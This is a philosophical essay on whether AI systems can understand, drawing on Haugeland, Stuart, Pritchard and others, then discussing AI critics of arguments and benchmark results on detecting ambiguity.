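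A critic might say that a chatbot can't even make a claim. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs have literal meanings only if there are certain intentions behind them, and that models can't plausibly have the right kind of intentions. If they're right, there is no claim for the chatbot to answer for. But the argument from reasons then depends on a view about intentions, and anyone who thinks a chatbot can have intentions will reject it.

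### Giving a damn

John Haugeland based his version of the argument on caring. In the words of *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University lecture notes on his work, "computers don't give a damn". He thought some stories make sense only to a reader with a self that guilt, shame or embarrassment can diminish. Someone translating a story about an embarrassing moment, for example, has to understand what is embarrassing about it.

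Haugeland gave a more general reason in an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). A thought can be about something only if it can be wrong about it, and wrong in a way that depends on the thing itself. Science achieves this by putting its theories at risk. Physicists have laws that permit only some experimental results, and experiments that may produce the others. Someone who didn't care about a conflict between the two couldn't be a scientist. In a crisis, scientists may also have to face giving up the whole theory, which Haugeland describes as a deeper kind of responsibility. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) defends the view in the debate about language models and makes this sort of care a condition of any understanding at all. (Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers have a related doubt about whether a computer can grasp why consistency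 matters.)

Caring helps people understand things because it makes them go back and check. But a bored student may understand quadratic equations and not care whether he gets the next one right. Haugeland could answer that the student cares about other things, and that he could never have learned algebra if nothing had ever mattered to him. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people come to understand, and we would need a further argument to show that nothing could come to understand in a different way.

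Haugeland also says that people can choose whether to follow a rule, whereas a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. This compares a whole person with a computer's low-level operations. A network has no choice about multiplying its numbers, but a person doesn't choose whether their neurons fire either. A chatbot can refuse an instruction, and sometimes does. Haugeland would presumably say that it is only following a higher-priority rule. He calls the suggestion that a person who refuses out of conscience is doing the same "absurd, and even vile". He may be right about people, but he doesn't give an argument there that would distinguish them from chatbots.

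One part of Haugeland's case is now weaker. He recalls the sentence "The box was in the pen", which Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used in 1960 to show how hard translation would be for a machine. A human translator knows that boxes don't fit inside fountain pens, so the pen must be a playpen. Haugeland says that the older, rule-based AI never got better than dismal results on problems like this. Language models now handle such sentences routinely, with no obvious sign that they care about the things described. This doesn't refute him, because his target was the older kind of system, but the failures of machines no longer support his argument about caring.

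### A crow and a trap

These criteria can also be applied to animals. In 2009 Alex Taylor and colleagues published a test of six New Caledonian crows. Each bird had to get food out of a clear horizontal tube without moving the food over a trap, where it would be lost. Three crows learned to do this, and they kept avoiding the trap after the researchers removed incidental features of the tube that the birds might have been using as cues. The same three then solved a problem with a table, which looked quite different from the tube but also had a hole to avoid. Great apes in an earlier study hadn't transferred a solution in this way.

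Taylor and colleagues took this to suggest that the crows were reasoning about causes and weren't just reacting to how the tube looked. But when the tube contained both a trap and a hole that the food could safely fall through, the crows didn't reliably avoid the trap. Perhaps they understood that food falls into holes, but not that the floor of the trap keeps it out of reach. It seems natural to call this partial understanding, since a crow that can apply what it learned from a tube to a table evidently has some grasp of why food disappears.

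Yet the crow can't justify anything, so if understanding requires a place in Sellars's community of people who give reasons, the crow doesn't understand. Neither does a toddler who fetches a stool to reach the biscuits. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the same problem for theories of reasoning. On Paul Boghossian's account, someone reasons only if she takes her premises to justify her conclusion. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject such accounts as too intellectual because they exclude much of the reasoning that animals do and much of what people do unconsciously.

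Brandom accepts the consequence, since he separates animals' awareness of their surroundings from the conceptual understanding of people who speak. His position is reasonable for arguments, since nobody expects a crow to find the fault in the argument about laws. But it isn't reasonable for tubes and biscuits, so answerability can't be a condition of understanding in general. Wittgenstein's criterion has the opposite weakness. It admits crows and toddlers because they are alive and behave somewhat as we do, but it also admits newborn babies, who understand hardly anything, so meeting it shows little about what a creature understands.

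*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recommends that researchers who study AI learn from this work on animals. This seems like good advice, partly because researchers who study crows can't rely on conversation, so they have to change the apparatus and see whether the ability survives. They also have to be careful about what a failure shows. In an older experiment, a capuchin monkey learned to avoid a trap in a tube and kept avoiding it after the experimenters turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless. This looked like mindless rule-following until other researchers found that adult humans also avoid a harmless trap.

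### Success and credit

Pritchard holds that understanding is a cognitive achievement, roughly a success that someone owes to her own ability. If an archer hits the target because a gust of wind corrects a bad shot, her success is not an achievement. Similarly, a child who only repeats the fire chief's explanation owes most of his success to the chief, while one who sees for himself why the wiring mattered deserves some of the credit.

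The credit for an AI's success doesn't always belong to the people who made it. It does in the case of Block's conversation machine, whose programmers thought of every pun. But the researchers who trained the network that learned to add by rotating had to take it apart to discover its method, so they hadn't given it that method. They did give it the training that produced the method, just as a teacher gives her pupils exercises, and we don't conclude from the exercises that only the teacher understands the lesson.

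"Credit" has two meanings, which is a difficulty for the argument from achievement. The archer gets credit in both senses, because her skill explains why the arrow hit the target and she deserves praise for it. A machine's ability can explain its success even if praising the machine makes no sense, just as a good heart explains why a runner recovers quickly. The argument excludes machines only if understanding requires deserving praise.

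### Stuart on skill and responsibility

Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, argues that pragmatic understanding requires responsibility as well as skill. This is the kind of understanding shown in skilled activity, such as a biologist's understanding of what she can do with fruit flies in her laboratory. On his definition, someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if she has the skills to manipulate it, or parts of it, robustly and successfully in pursuit of her goals, and she is responsible, in a way that merits praise, for having gained those skills.

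He requires skills, not just abilities, because abilities are too easy to have. Someone with perfect eyesight can see more of an X-ray than her short-sighted colleague without understanding more of it. A radiologist who can spot a tumour understands more because she learned to do it through deliberate practice and can direct how she looks.

Stuart thinks AI fails the second condition because responsibility requires awareness of the consequences of one's actions and control over them. He says that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, isn't aware of what a protein is. He adds that algorithms are sets of rules, which aren't agents and so can't act intentionally. He follows what he takes to be the majority view among philosophers of AI rather than trying to prove that no AI could be responsible. He also applies his conclusion beyond pragmatic understanding. Explaining something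 well usually takes skill with concepts, so he thinks AI algorithms can't understand why things happen, or understand a whole subject, where that skill is necessary.

Rules aren't agents, but a machine that runs on rules could still be one, just as a machine could cook by following a recipe that can't itself cook. The point about AlphaFold is convincing, but a language model, unlike AlphaFold, can define a protein and answer questions about it. Stuart argues that it still isn't aware of proteins because its symbols have no connection to the world, so this step depends on the argument about grounding.

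The requirement of responsibility is also doubtful for people. Children learn their first language without setting out to, and nobody holds them responsible for learning it, but they understand what their parents say. Or suppose surgeons could transfer a dead mechanic's skills to a sleeping patient, and she woke up able to find the fault in any engine and explain it to an apprentice. We wouldn't praise her for these skills, but I would ask her why my car had stopped, and I think we would say that she understood engines.

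Stuart partly anticipates this. He allows for a "deviant" kind of pragmatic understanding that earns no praise, such as an adult's understanding of a simple new traffic sign, but he thinks science is mainly interested in the praiseworthy kind. That is a reasonable view of what we admire in scientists, but it implies that praise marks one valuable kind of understanding and isn't required for every kind. He worries that if we dropped responsibility, we would have to credit calculators and telescopes with understanding, because their abilities far exceed ours. But a list of abilities like Hills's already excludes a telescope, which can't follow an explanation or say what would happen if a lens were missing.

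Stuart is more positive about what AI can do for others. As a tool, AlphaFold extends what biologists can do with proteins, and by learning to use it they gain skills and therefore pragmatic understanding. It can also be a collaborator in a limited sense. Its contributions may be relevant, direct and hard to replace, but it shows no leadership. Some members of a laboratory have the skills and take responsibility for the results, while the program contributes its abilities, and Stuart is willing to attribute the understanding to the laboratory as a whole.

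### What a laboratory understands

In 2015 two teams at the CERN laboratory published a joint paper, with more than 5,000 authors, measuring the mass of the Higgs boson. Very probably none of them could have explained every part of the detectors, the software and the statistics. Yet the teams could answer almost any reasonable what-if question well, because some member knew the answer and the others knew whom to ask. It seems natural to say that the teams understood the measurement, though no single member fully understood it.

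The physics teams aren't living creatures and don't wince or wriggle, so a follower of Wittgenstein has to say that "the teams understood it" is shorthand for facts about the members. Perhaps it is, but those facts would have to include how the members' knowledge fits together, which is a fact about the group. The teams do much better on answerability, since they can defend, correct or withdraw a result, and other physicists will hold them responsible for it.

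Stuart discusses the view, which he regards as controversial, that a laboratory is an entity in its own right, with skills and responsibility that none of its members has. He also doubts that small amounts of responsibility add up, and observes that no court would try a large group of ants, dogs or babies as a human adult, however much harm they did together. This is a good point about courts, but an ant colony that reroutes its trail around an obstacle may still solve a problem that no ant could solve. A group may therefore be able to work something out even if we cannot blame it for what it does.

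Anyone who accepts that groups can understand should find it harder to insist that only a person can. A defender of the persons-only view can still reply that every group we credit with understanding has people in it. This reply has some force, since the physicists' questions get good answers only because individual physicists understand the parts. The example shows that what understands needn't itself be a living being, but not that understanding could exist without any living being involved.

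### Defenders of machine minds

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reverse the argument from use. In *Going Whole Hog* they claim that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). According to Millière and Buckner's summary, their argument starts from our everyday skill at recognising acts such as answering a question. We can see that a chatbot has answered us, just as we can with a person. An answer makes sense only if whoever gives it has beliefs and intentions, so good reason to think that the chatbot answered is also good reason to think that it has them.

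The first step is plausible, but the second needs more argument. A ticket machine that displays "Platform 4" when a passenger asks for the next train to Leeds has answered her question in an ordinary sense, and nobody would infer that it has intentions. Cappelen and Dever could say that a chatbot's answers belong to a much larger pattern of reasoning, asking and correcting. That is true, but then the case for intentions rests on that pattern, so ordinary talk is only a starting point and we have to examine the pattern itself.

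In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a weaker conclusion by replying to two common ways of explaining away a model's apparent mind. One, which they call the robustness strategy, is to point to failures on slightly altered tasks. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died or that the surgeon was a man.

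Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with the Moses illusion. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, though it was Noah who took them. We don't conclude that these people can't reason. A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. It may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters. These replies work well against critics who rely on a single failure. They are weaker when the failures are frequent, or when a model persists in a mistake after someone points it out, since people who fall for the Moses illusion usually correct themselves.

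The other strategy appeals to where a model's behaviour comes from. If training on human text is enough to explain why a model writes as though it understood, we don't seem to need to suppose that it does. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one that doesn't mention a mind is better. Often they don't compete. We can explain why a woman shouted by describing her neurons or by saying that she was angry, and both explanations may be true. Predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a logic problem, so a system might learn to reason while learning to predict. And "it predicts tokens" isn't clearly the better explanation, since we can't use it to work out which problems a model will solve. They concede that the strategy has more force against a model's reports of its own experiences.

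They conclude that we may cautiously attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models, provided we understand these in an undemanding way. For example, a belief might be an internal state that has a content and plays the right part in guiding what the system does. They admit that this may not be all there is to human belief, but they think it is a real mental state and not just a technical definition. Haugeland's followers will deny this, because they think a state isn't a belief at all if nobody cares about getting it right. The paper makes a valuable contribution by showing that the usual debunking arguments fail, but someone who thinks only persons can understand can accept that result without changing their view.

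### An agent that keeps going

Most of these arguments are about a system that answers and then stops. Suppose instead that an AI agent maintains a widely used piece of software for six months. In March it announces that a change is safe. Users report crashes, and the agent discovers that it had used the word "timeout" for two different settings. It withdraws the announcement, fixes the code, adds a test and makes a note of the confusion. In May it catches a similar mistake because of the note, before the mistake affects anyone.

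This agent still isn't alive, so it won't persuade those who think only living beings can understand. But it shows far more of the behaviour we use to judge whether someone understands, including how it responds when things go wrong. We can also credit the agent with its success in May, in the first sense of "credit", because an ability it acquired by correcting an earlier mistake best explains that success. The developers had never heard of the two settings, so it would be odd to give them all the credit.

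Its case against Stuart's exclusion is harder to judge. He says that skills can't be programmed, but the agent learned this one on the job. The remaining question is whether it acted intentionally. According to Millière and Buckner, Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps, and many systems built on language models arguably meet this condition. Butlin sets a higher standard for desires, which most of these systems fail to meet because their designers supply their goals. Leonard Dung treats agency as a matter of degree and rates such systems low on autonomy. On these accounts, the software agent may have enough control to learn a skill but not enough to deserve praise for it.

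The agent is also partly answerable for what it says. Users can quote its March announcement back to it, and it will defend what it said or take it back. But if the crashes cost somebody money, the company will have to pay, and the agent will lose nothing. It is even harder to establish whether the agent cares about the truth. We could arrange for it to discover a serious error of its own that nobody else would ever notice, when reporting the error would mean missing its target. If it reported the error anyway, Haugeland would say that it had only done what its training made it do. We might say something similar about a person whose parents brought her up to be honest, but we wouldn't conclude that she doesn't care about the truth.

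## Whether a critic of arguments needs to understand them

People who use the agent's software benefit from its note about "timeout" whether or not the agent cares about the truth. The same may be true of an AI critic, which points out unclear concepts and faulty reasoning in a person's writing but leaves the writer to decide the question. If she can use its comments no matter what produced them, she has little reason to ask whether it understands her argument.

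### Proposals for an AI critic

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, proposed an assistant for people who are trying to reach a moral judgment. The user says what she thinks, and the assistant questions her. It would warn her when a word she relies on has several meanings, drawing on dictionaries, records of how people use the word, and the work of ethicists, since words like "death", "guilt" and "person" often carry disputed value judgments. It would also show her faults in her logic, either by writing out her argument in formal notation or by comparing it with a list of common fallacies. Typical questions would be "What do you mean with this word?" and "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" (It would even warn her if she had slept too little to make an important decision.)

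Yet Lara and Deckers doubt that a computer could grasp why consistency matters. They describe Geoff, who grew up eating mussels and finds some on a beach. A computer could reason that if Geoff approves of other people eating mussels, consistency requires him to approve of eating them himself. But they say it would do so only because somebody had programmed it to apply that principle. It isn't a truth of logic that consistency is good, so valuing consistency takes a moral judgment, and they think moral judgments require emotional sensitivity. Suppose Geoff finds unknown animals that look like mussels, and they say "cook me" as he is about to boil them. He might be so touched that he changes his mind. Lara and Deckers know of no computer that is at all sensitive to people's moral interests.

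They use this as a reason not to let machines make moral decisions, but it doesn't count against the assistant. The user believes she ought to be consistent, so the assistant only has to show her that two of her claims conflict. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, developed the idea into a design called SocrAI, which would have no consciousness, intentionality or free will.

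Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, list six kinds of tool for professional philosophers. The tools would find literature, summarise it, relate positions to one another, simulate a philosopher, translate arguments into formal logic, and reason from large stores of propositions. Clay and Ontiveros expect the last two to expose equivocations. For example, a philosopher might notice that the reasoning tool evaluates two of her premises differently although they share a term. The simulation tool would answer questions such as what Philippa Foot would say about a problem, and they say it would be "useful even if there was no sense in which it understands anything". That seems right about a sparring partner, who can be stimulating and often wrong. It is less obvious that a critic could be useful without understanding, since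 people rely on its comments to find their mistakes.

### The lawgiver argument, step by step

A short version of the argument about laws shows what a critic has to do:

1. Laws require a lawgiver.
2. There are laws of nature.
3. So nature has a lawgiver.

The critic first finds a word that both premises depend on, "law". A program that lists repeated words could do this without any understanding. But it would miss a shift in meaning between two different words, as when someone moves from "natural" to "normal".

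Next, the critic separates the senses of the word. A dictionary lists both the rule and the regularity, and several others, such as the legal profession. Picking the two that matter takes linguistic understanding, at least in the sense of being able to tell from the context which meaning each premise requires.

The critic then checks each premise under each sense:

| | "Law" means a rule to be obeyed | "Law" means a regularity in how things behave |
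|---|---|---|
| Laws require a lawgiver | True of statutes, though customary law can grow up without anybody laying it down | Not true by definition, and the argument gives no reason to believe it |
| There are laws of nature | Hard to accept unless one already believes that somebody gives nature its rules | True, since planets move in regular orbits, for example |

Filling in the table takes some understanding of law and science. It also takes restraint not to write "false" for the claim that nature has rules to obey. Many religious people believe that God laid down such rules, and the critic isn't supposed to decide whether they are right. Read in that sense, the argument is faulty because it presupposes the belief it was meant to support.

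The table shows that neither sense supports both premises. If "law" means a rule throughout, the argument is valid but assumes what it sets out to prove. If it means a regularity throughout, the argument is valid but its first premise has no support. Both premises look acceptable only if the word changes its meaning, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. We can write that mixed reading in logical notation:

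∀x (Rx → ∃y Lyx)

∃x (Sx ∧ Nx)

∴ ∃x (Nx ∧ ∃y Lyx)

Here Rx means that x is a rule to be obeyed, Sx that x is a regularity, Nx that x belongs to nature, and Lyx that y laid down x. In a world with one natural regularity, no rules, and nobody who lays anything down, the first line is true because there are no rules to serve as counterexamples. The second line is also true, but the conclusion is false. A program could verify this without any information about what the letters stand for. But somebody first had to translate "law" with two letters, R and S. If a tool used R for both, the same program would classify the argument as valid. Formal tools of the kind Clay and Ontiveros describe can therefore confirm an equivocation only after something has recognised it in ordinary language.

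Finally, the critic proposes a repair. It could replace "laws" in the second premise with "regularities" and add that regularities as exact and widespread as nature's require somebody to have set them up. The new argument is valid and does not need the original first premise, which suggests that human laws were only an analogy. Its weak point is now easy to see, because the added premise is what people dispute when they argue about whether the order in nature shows design. The critic could also have repaired the argument by restricting it to countries with parliaments, but it would then prove only that those countries have legislators, which is not what people who offer the argument want to show. A good repair requires understanding why the argument fails and what the arguer was trying to show.

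On an ability account, a critic that could do all this for new arguments would understand them. Whether it understood them on a model account would also depend on what inside it keeps the two senses apart. None of the steps obviously requires the critic to have an experience or the status of a person.

### Checking a criticism and trusting a verdict

Once the critic has stated its criticism, the user can check the table herself. She knows what a statute is and that planets have regular orbits, and she can see that she needed one sense of the word for the first premise and another for the second. Every entry would be just as good if the critic had copied the table from a textbook or hit on it by luck.

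Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, give an example of learning from a source that doesn't know what it is talking about. Two colleagues, Sonja and Rahij, have a running joke in which one tells the other that the statistics in their new paper are badly wrong. One day Rahij's joke prompts Sonja to think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Landes and colleagues add that she could have learned the same thing from a speech synthesiser whose gibberish happened to sound like Rahij. Sonja sees the mistake for herself, so she doesn't rely on the source's word.

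A proof checker spares mathematicians from relying on a proof's author, but with an AI critic the user has to do the checking. At an AI colloquium at the University of Oxford (2026), one speaker said that AI can now help people find verifiable justifications even though nothing guarantees its internal reasoning, and mentioned the mathematician Terence Tao as someone who benefits. Checking a justification is also usually easier than finding one. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, observes that people can recognise philosophy that is better than anything they could write.

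He also warns that the answers to philosophical questions are mostly unverifiable. That is a smaller problem for a critic than for a system meant to tell us whether nature has a lawgiver, because a critic's claim that "your two premises need different senses of 'law'" is much narrower. Still, no program can settle that claim the way a proof checker settles a step in a proof. Philosophers who think that laws of nature govern what happens, and don't just describe it, may find the table too simple. A user who doesn't know the subject well could also accept a confident but wrong criticism.

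The argument from checking works only if the critic gives its reasons. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, a commenter remembers a program that graded proofs in his logic class. It could show students whether they had succeeded but not where they had gone wrong, which is what they needed to learn. A bare verdict gives the user nothing to check. She may reasonably trust one from a proof grader that applies known rules, but if a language model gives only the verdict "this argument is invalid", she has to ask how it reached its answer, like the doctor with the perplexing patient.

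Checking also takes time, so the source of a criticism matters before the user has looked into it. If each criticism takes t minutes to check and a share p of them are sound, she will spend on average

t / p

minutes for every real fault she finds. With t at 6 minutes and p at 0.2, that is half an hour per fault. With p at 0.8 it is seven and a half minutes. Landes and colleagues make the point with a third colleague, Billy, who is trained in statistics. If he asks Sonja whether she ran the right tests, she has a good reason to go back and look, but she can laugh off the same question from Rahij. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues similarly, in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), that an expert's having written a text is evidence that the view in it is worth thinking about. This is a good reason to be choosy about what one reads, but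 it doesn't require that the critic understand anything. A critic could earn the same attention with a record of being right.

### What the user cannot check

A user can check the faults that a critic reports, but not the ones it misses. Suppose that 50 of a writer's 100 drafts contain a serious fault, and that her critic catches 80 percent of these and never raises a false alarm. It passes 60 drafts, of which 10 are faulty, so a draft that it passes has a one in six chance of a serious fault. If it catches only 40 percent, it passes 80 drafts, of which 30 are faulty, and the chance is more than one in three. The writer sees the same message, "no faults found", in both cases.

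One reply is that human critics also miss faults, and we still show them our drafts. Another is that the critic could list the words it examined and the senses it considered, so that the user might notice that it left out the sense in which laws govern. This would help, but she can't add a sense that she hasn't thought of either. She can treat the critic's silence as evidence that her argument is sound only as far as she has reason to think the critic is reliable for arguments like hers.

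Understanding, in the sense of a wide ability or a good internal model, is relevant here because it would be a reason to expect the critic to do well on arguments unlike those in any test. A long and varied record could be a reason too, even if nobody knew how the critic worked. The philosopher Daniel Greco, who has been paid to look for philosophical blunders in the most advanced models, describes his experience in an essay quoted by Leiter Reports' *Philosopher Daniel Greco is training AI systems to replace him* (2026). He says that finding an error now takes hours of expert work, and usually a misleading prompt. This is encouraging about how often the models are right. But an error that takes an expert hours to find is one that most users will never find. (A reader who had tested only the free version of Claude replied that its answers still fell apart when he pressed it.)

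A different objection is that some correct criticisms aren't worth making. A critic could correctly complain that customary law has no single lawgiver, but if "statutes" replaced "laws" in the first premise to fix this, the argument would still go wrong in the same place. Choosing the fault that matters seems to take a sense of what the argument is for. In the discussion of Greco's essay, one philosopher quotes an Anthropic document that lists choosing which problems matter among the things people still do better "for now". He says this matches what he sees in philosophy.

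The user can do some of the choosing, because she may see at once which of five listed faults threatens her conclusion. But a longer list leaves more of the choosing to her, and a beginner may spend an hour on customary law. A better reply is that the critic could rank the faults by asking what would happen if the user repaired each one. If she repairs the point about customary law, the conclusion still depends on the ambiguity, whereas repairing the ambiguity makes the conclusion depend on a new and controversial premise. The ambiguity is therefore the more important fault.

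In the later discussion on Leiter Reports, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero argues that much of philosophy consists of this sort of mapping, trying objections against a view until one works, and that AI is bound to excel at it. He may be too optimistic, since possible objections are endless and most are silly. Greco reports, though, that when he asks a model an unusual question, it typically sees what he's getting at. If so, the objection shows that a good critic needs some understanding of the argument's purpose, but not that the critic must share that purpose or care whether anybody achieves it.

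### Whether users will check

People often don't check what a machine tells them. Landes and colleagues mention lawyers who had a language model write their briefs and filed them without verifying the contents. If users treat a critic's comments the same way, the argument from checking describes something they could do but don't.

Lara and Deckers worry about this in other people's proposals. In one, the user ranks her values and the system recommends what she should do. Its designers, Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, admit that it might encourage deference more than reflection. Lara and Deckers want to avoid the problem by having the user speak first and the assistant ask questions. But they also expect people to trust the assistant more than a human adviser, because it seems free of human failings. They welcome this trust because it would make good reasons harder to resist, but it would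 do the same for bad reasons.

Asking questions isn't a complete safeguard either. Landes and colleagues point out that "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is advice phrased as a question. Similarly, "Do you know that 'law' has two meanings?" gives the user most of the answer, while "What does 'law' mean in each of your premises?" leaves her to work out the meanings herself. Landes and colleagues conclude that much depends on how users regard the machine, because they will stop thinking if they see it as an authority and ignore it if they see it as a joker.

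These concerns justify designing critics carefully, but they give little reason to require that critics understand arguments. A student can defer to a brilliant logician as blindly as to a chatbot, and will probably do so more readily. The critic's understanding does affect how harmful that deference is, because people who don't check will be wrong as often as their critic is.

### Concepts that come from experience

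The philosopher Dan Kaufman's attack on his colleagues' enthusiasm for AI began the later discussion on Leiter Reports. He asks how software could help philosophers understand things it can't feel or care about, such as beauty, value, obligation and virtue. Pain is perhaps a clearer case. Bentham's Bulldog considers the worry that an AI that had never felt pleasure or pain might not see why pleasure is desirable and pain is not.

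His first reply is that AI systems learn from what people have written, so they will pick up many human intuitions, and the output of current models already reflects the intuition that intense, pointless pain is bad. This is enough for many of a critic's tasks. For example, someone might argue that pain is good for us because it protects us from injury, and that we should want what is good for us, so we should want to be in pain. This argument confuses two senses of "good for us", useful and pleasant to have, and a critic could learn the difference from books, for instance books about dentistry.

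The critic might do worse with a premise such as "a pain that you don't mind isn't bad". Some patients say that they feel pain but that it doesn't bother them, and people who have read about these cases disagree about what to conclude. A critic that had only read about pain might give this premise too much or too little credit, with no sign in its wording that something was missing. The user has felt pain, so if the critic states the premise and the reasons for doubting it, she can bring her own experience to the question, as she brings her own commitment to consistency in Lara and Deckers's design. But if the critic's lack of experience leads it to pass over the premise, it has missed another fault, which the user may not notice.

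Bentham's Bulldog also replies that if moral reflection requires consciousness, we should create conscious AIs to do it. For a critic of arguments, that seems very hard to justify, because we would be making something that can suffer in order to get better comments on a small number of premises, which we could show to a friend instead.

### The user's own understanding

A user may also want to understand the argument better herself. A critic can tell her in one sentence that she has equivocated, but, like a teacher, it can't make her understand just by telling her.

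For this reason, Landes and colleagues distinguish authority machines, whose advice the user is meant to follow, from inspiration machines, whose output she is meant to think about. Their test is what happens when the machine is no longer available. Suppose that the day after her critic commented on the lawgiver argument, the user hears that theories are guesses, evolution is a theory, and therefore evolution is a guess. Having learned only that "law" has two meanings won't help her, but if she understood why the lawgiver argument failed, she will ask what "theory" means in each premise.

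How much the user gains doesn't depend in any simple way on how much the machine understands. Landes and colleagues cite research showing that people who constantly used satellite navigation became worse at finding their way, and that professional Go players improved after watching how AI programs played. The programs weren't designed to teach. The players probably improved because they had to work out for themselves why the moves were good, whereas a driver who is told to turn left has nothing to work out.

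Landes and colleagues give two further reasons for avoiding authority machines. We owe it to our community to use our own moral judgment, and good character takes practice. These reasons apply more to moral questions than to the lawgiver argument, where the worst result of deferring is usually learning very little. Inspiration machines have a practical disadvantage too. Lara admits that constant questioning can be unpleasant, and that only people who already value an examined life are likely to put up with it.

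In 2026 philosophers argued about whether working things out for oneself has a value that good results can't replace. Greco claimed that AI could do philosophy without destroying the value of doing it. He compared philosophy with chess, which people still enjoy learning now that computers can teach it, and imagined salons where people discuss philosophical questions without paying a professor. A reader on Leiter Reports objected that Greco had changed the subject from experts to beginners. Greco also discusses the folk tale of John Henry, in which a steam drill replaces a man who took pride in his skill. Cheaper railways don't make up for what he lost. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman (2026) asks a similar question about work in general.

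The dispute intensified in August, when the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, much as a heavy-handed supervisor might with a doctoral student. The journal then banned AI-authored work. Its new policy, as reported in Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, states that journals exist partly to identify talented researchers, and that there are few other ways to do this. This is a reason to want human authors even if the machine's arguments are excellent.

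Kaufman's reason is different. He thinks philosophy resembles literature more than science and will never produce a body of agreed truths, so it matters whose voice we are hearing. One commenter replied that philosophy has made lasting progress, for example on whether matter consists of atoms. Another, whom a later comment identifies as Mitchell-Yellin, argued that even if philosophy does aim at truths, it may be valuable for philosophers to come to grasp something through their own work, alone or with others, and that this value may outweigh the time AI saves. On the other side, the blog Inframethodology (2026) quotes the philosopher Kodsi as saying of academic writing, "What matters is the research, not the researcher."

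Kodsi's view is convincing when other people need the result. A hospital that wants to know whether an argument for a new triage rule is sound has no reason to care who finds any flaw in it. The view is much less convincing for a student, or for anyone else who took up a question to understand it, because having somebody else understand it doesn't give her what she wants.

A critic threatens this value less than a ghostwriter does, because the user still has to write the argument and repair it. But finding the fault is often the part of the work that teaches her most, so she loses something if the critic always finds it first. She can largely avoid this by looking for the fault herself before she asks, as chess players often review a lost game on their own before checking it with a computer.

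## How well AI systems find ambiguity and faulty reasoning

Chess players have good reason to trust a computer's review of their games because chess programs play far better than people do. People who use AI to criticize writing need similar evidence that it does this well. An AI critic may have to notice that a sentence is ambiguous, state its possible meanings, name the fallacy in a short argument, or find the fault that matters in a long text. Researchers have mostly tested these tasks separately, and a model can be good at one and bad at another.

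### Noticing that a sentence is ambiguous

Much of this work builds on AmbiEnt, a set of test items that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) explains that each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. An item with several readings can have several right answers. For example, an item in this style could pair the premise "Nature obeys laws" with the hypothesis "Somebody laid down rules for nature". The premise entails the hypothesis if "laws" means rules that somebody lays down, but leaves it open if "laws" means regularities.

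*Correct-Detect* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 124 AmbiEnt items. When asked directly whether the premise was ambiguous, the models acknowledged an ambiguity in at most 21 percent of cases. Most of the models in *Trick or Neat* (2025) also struggled, but some answered "yes" too often. A model that always answers "yes" will catch every ambiguous sentence, so a test also needs to include clear sentences and count the errors on them.

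Newer models do much better on at least one kind of ambiguity. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) concerns words like "this" and "here", which can refer to more than one thing. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy over the different kinds of item, so that always giving the same answer doesn't earn a high score. GPT-5.2 scored 0.942 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.894. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.444 to 0.855 when it could reason before answering. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost perfect, but it had also written the test. These results don't show whether the same models would notice a shift in the meaning of "law", where the difficulty lies in the concept rather than in what a word refers to.

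*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) tests something closer to a critic's work. The researchers planted three ambiguities in each business task, such as an imprecise definition, and told the models to identify exactly three. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.956, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.922 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.878. The fixed number kept the models from listing every possible ambiguity, but it also told them how many to look for, which a critic reading a draft wouldn't know. It also meant that each false alarm came with a miss.

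In all of these tests, somebody asks the model about ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) also looks at what models do when they are just given an ambiguous question, using 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones. It concludes that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask what the user means. This matters more when someone asks a chatbot to polish her argument about laws than when she asks for criticism, because the polished version may contain the same fallacy.

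### Stating the readings

Pointing out an ambiguity doesn't help much without explaining the possible readings, so *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) treats detecting an ambiguity and producing all the plausible readings as two tasks. Producing the readings is harder to score because the human annotators may miss some. The ambiguous questions in *Knowing but Not Showing* had more than four readings each on average, which is more than most people would think of when they ask a question.

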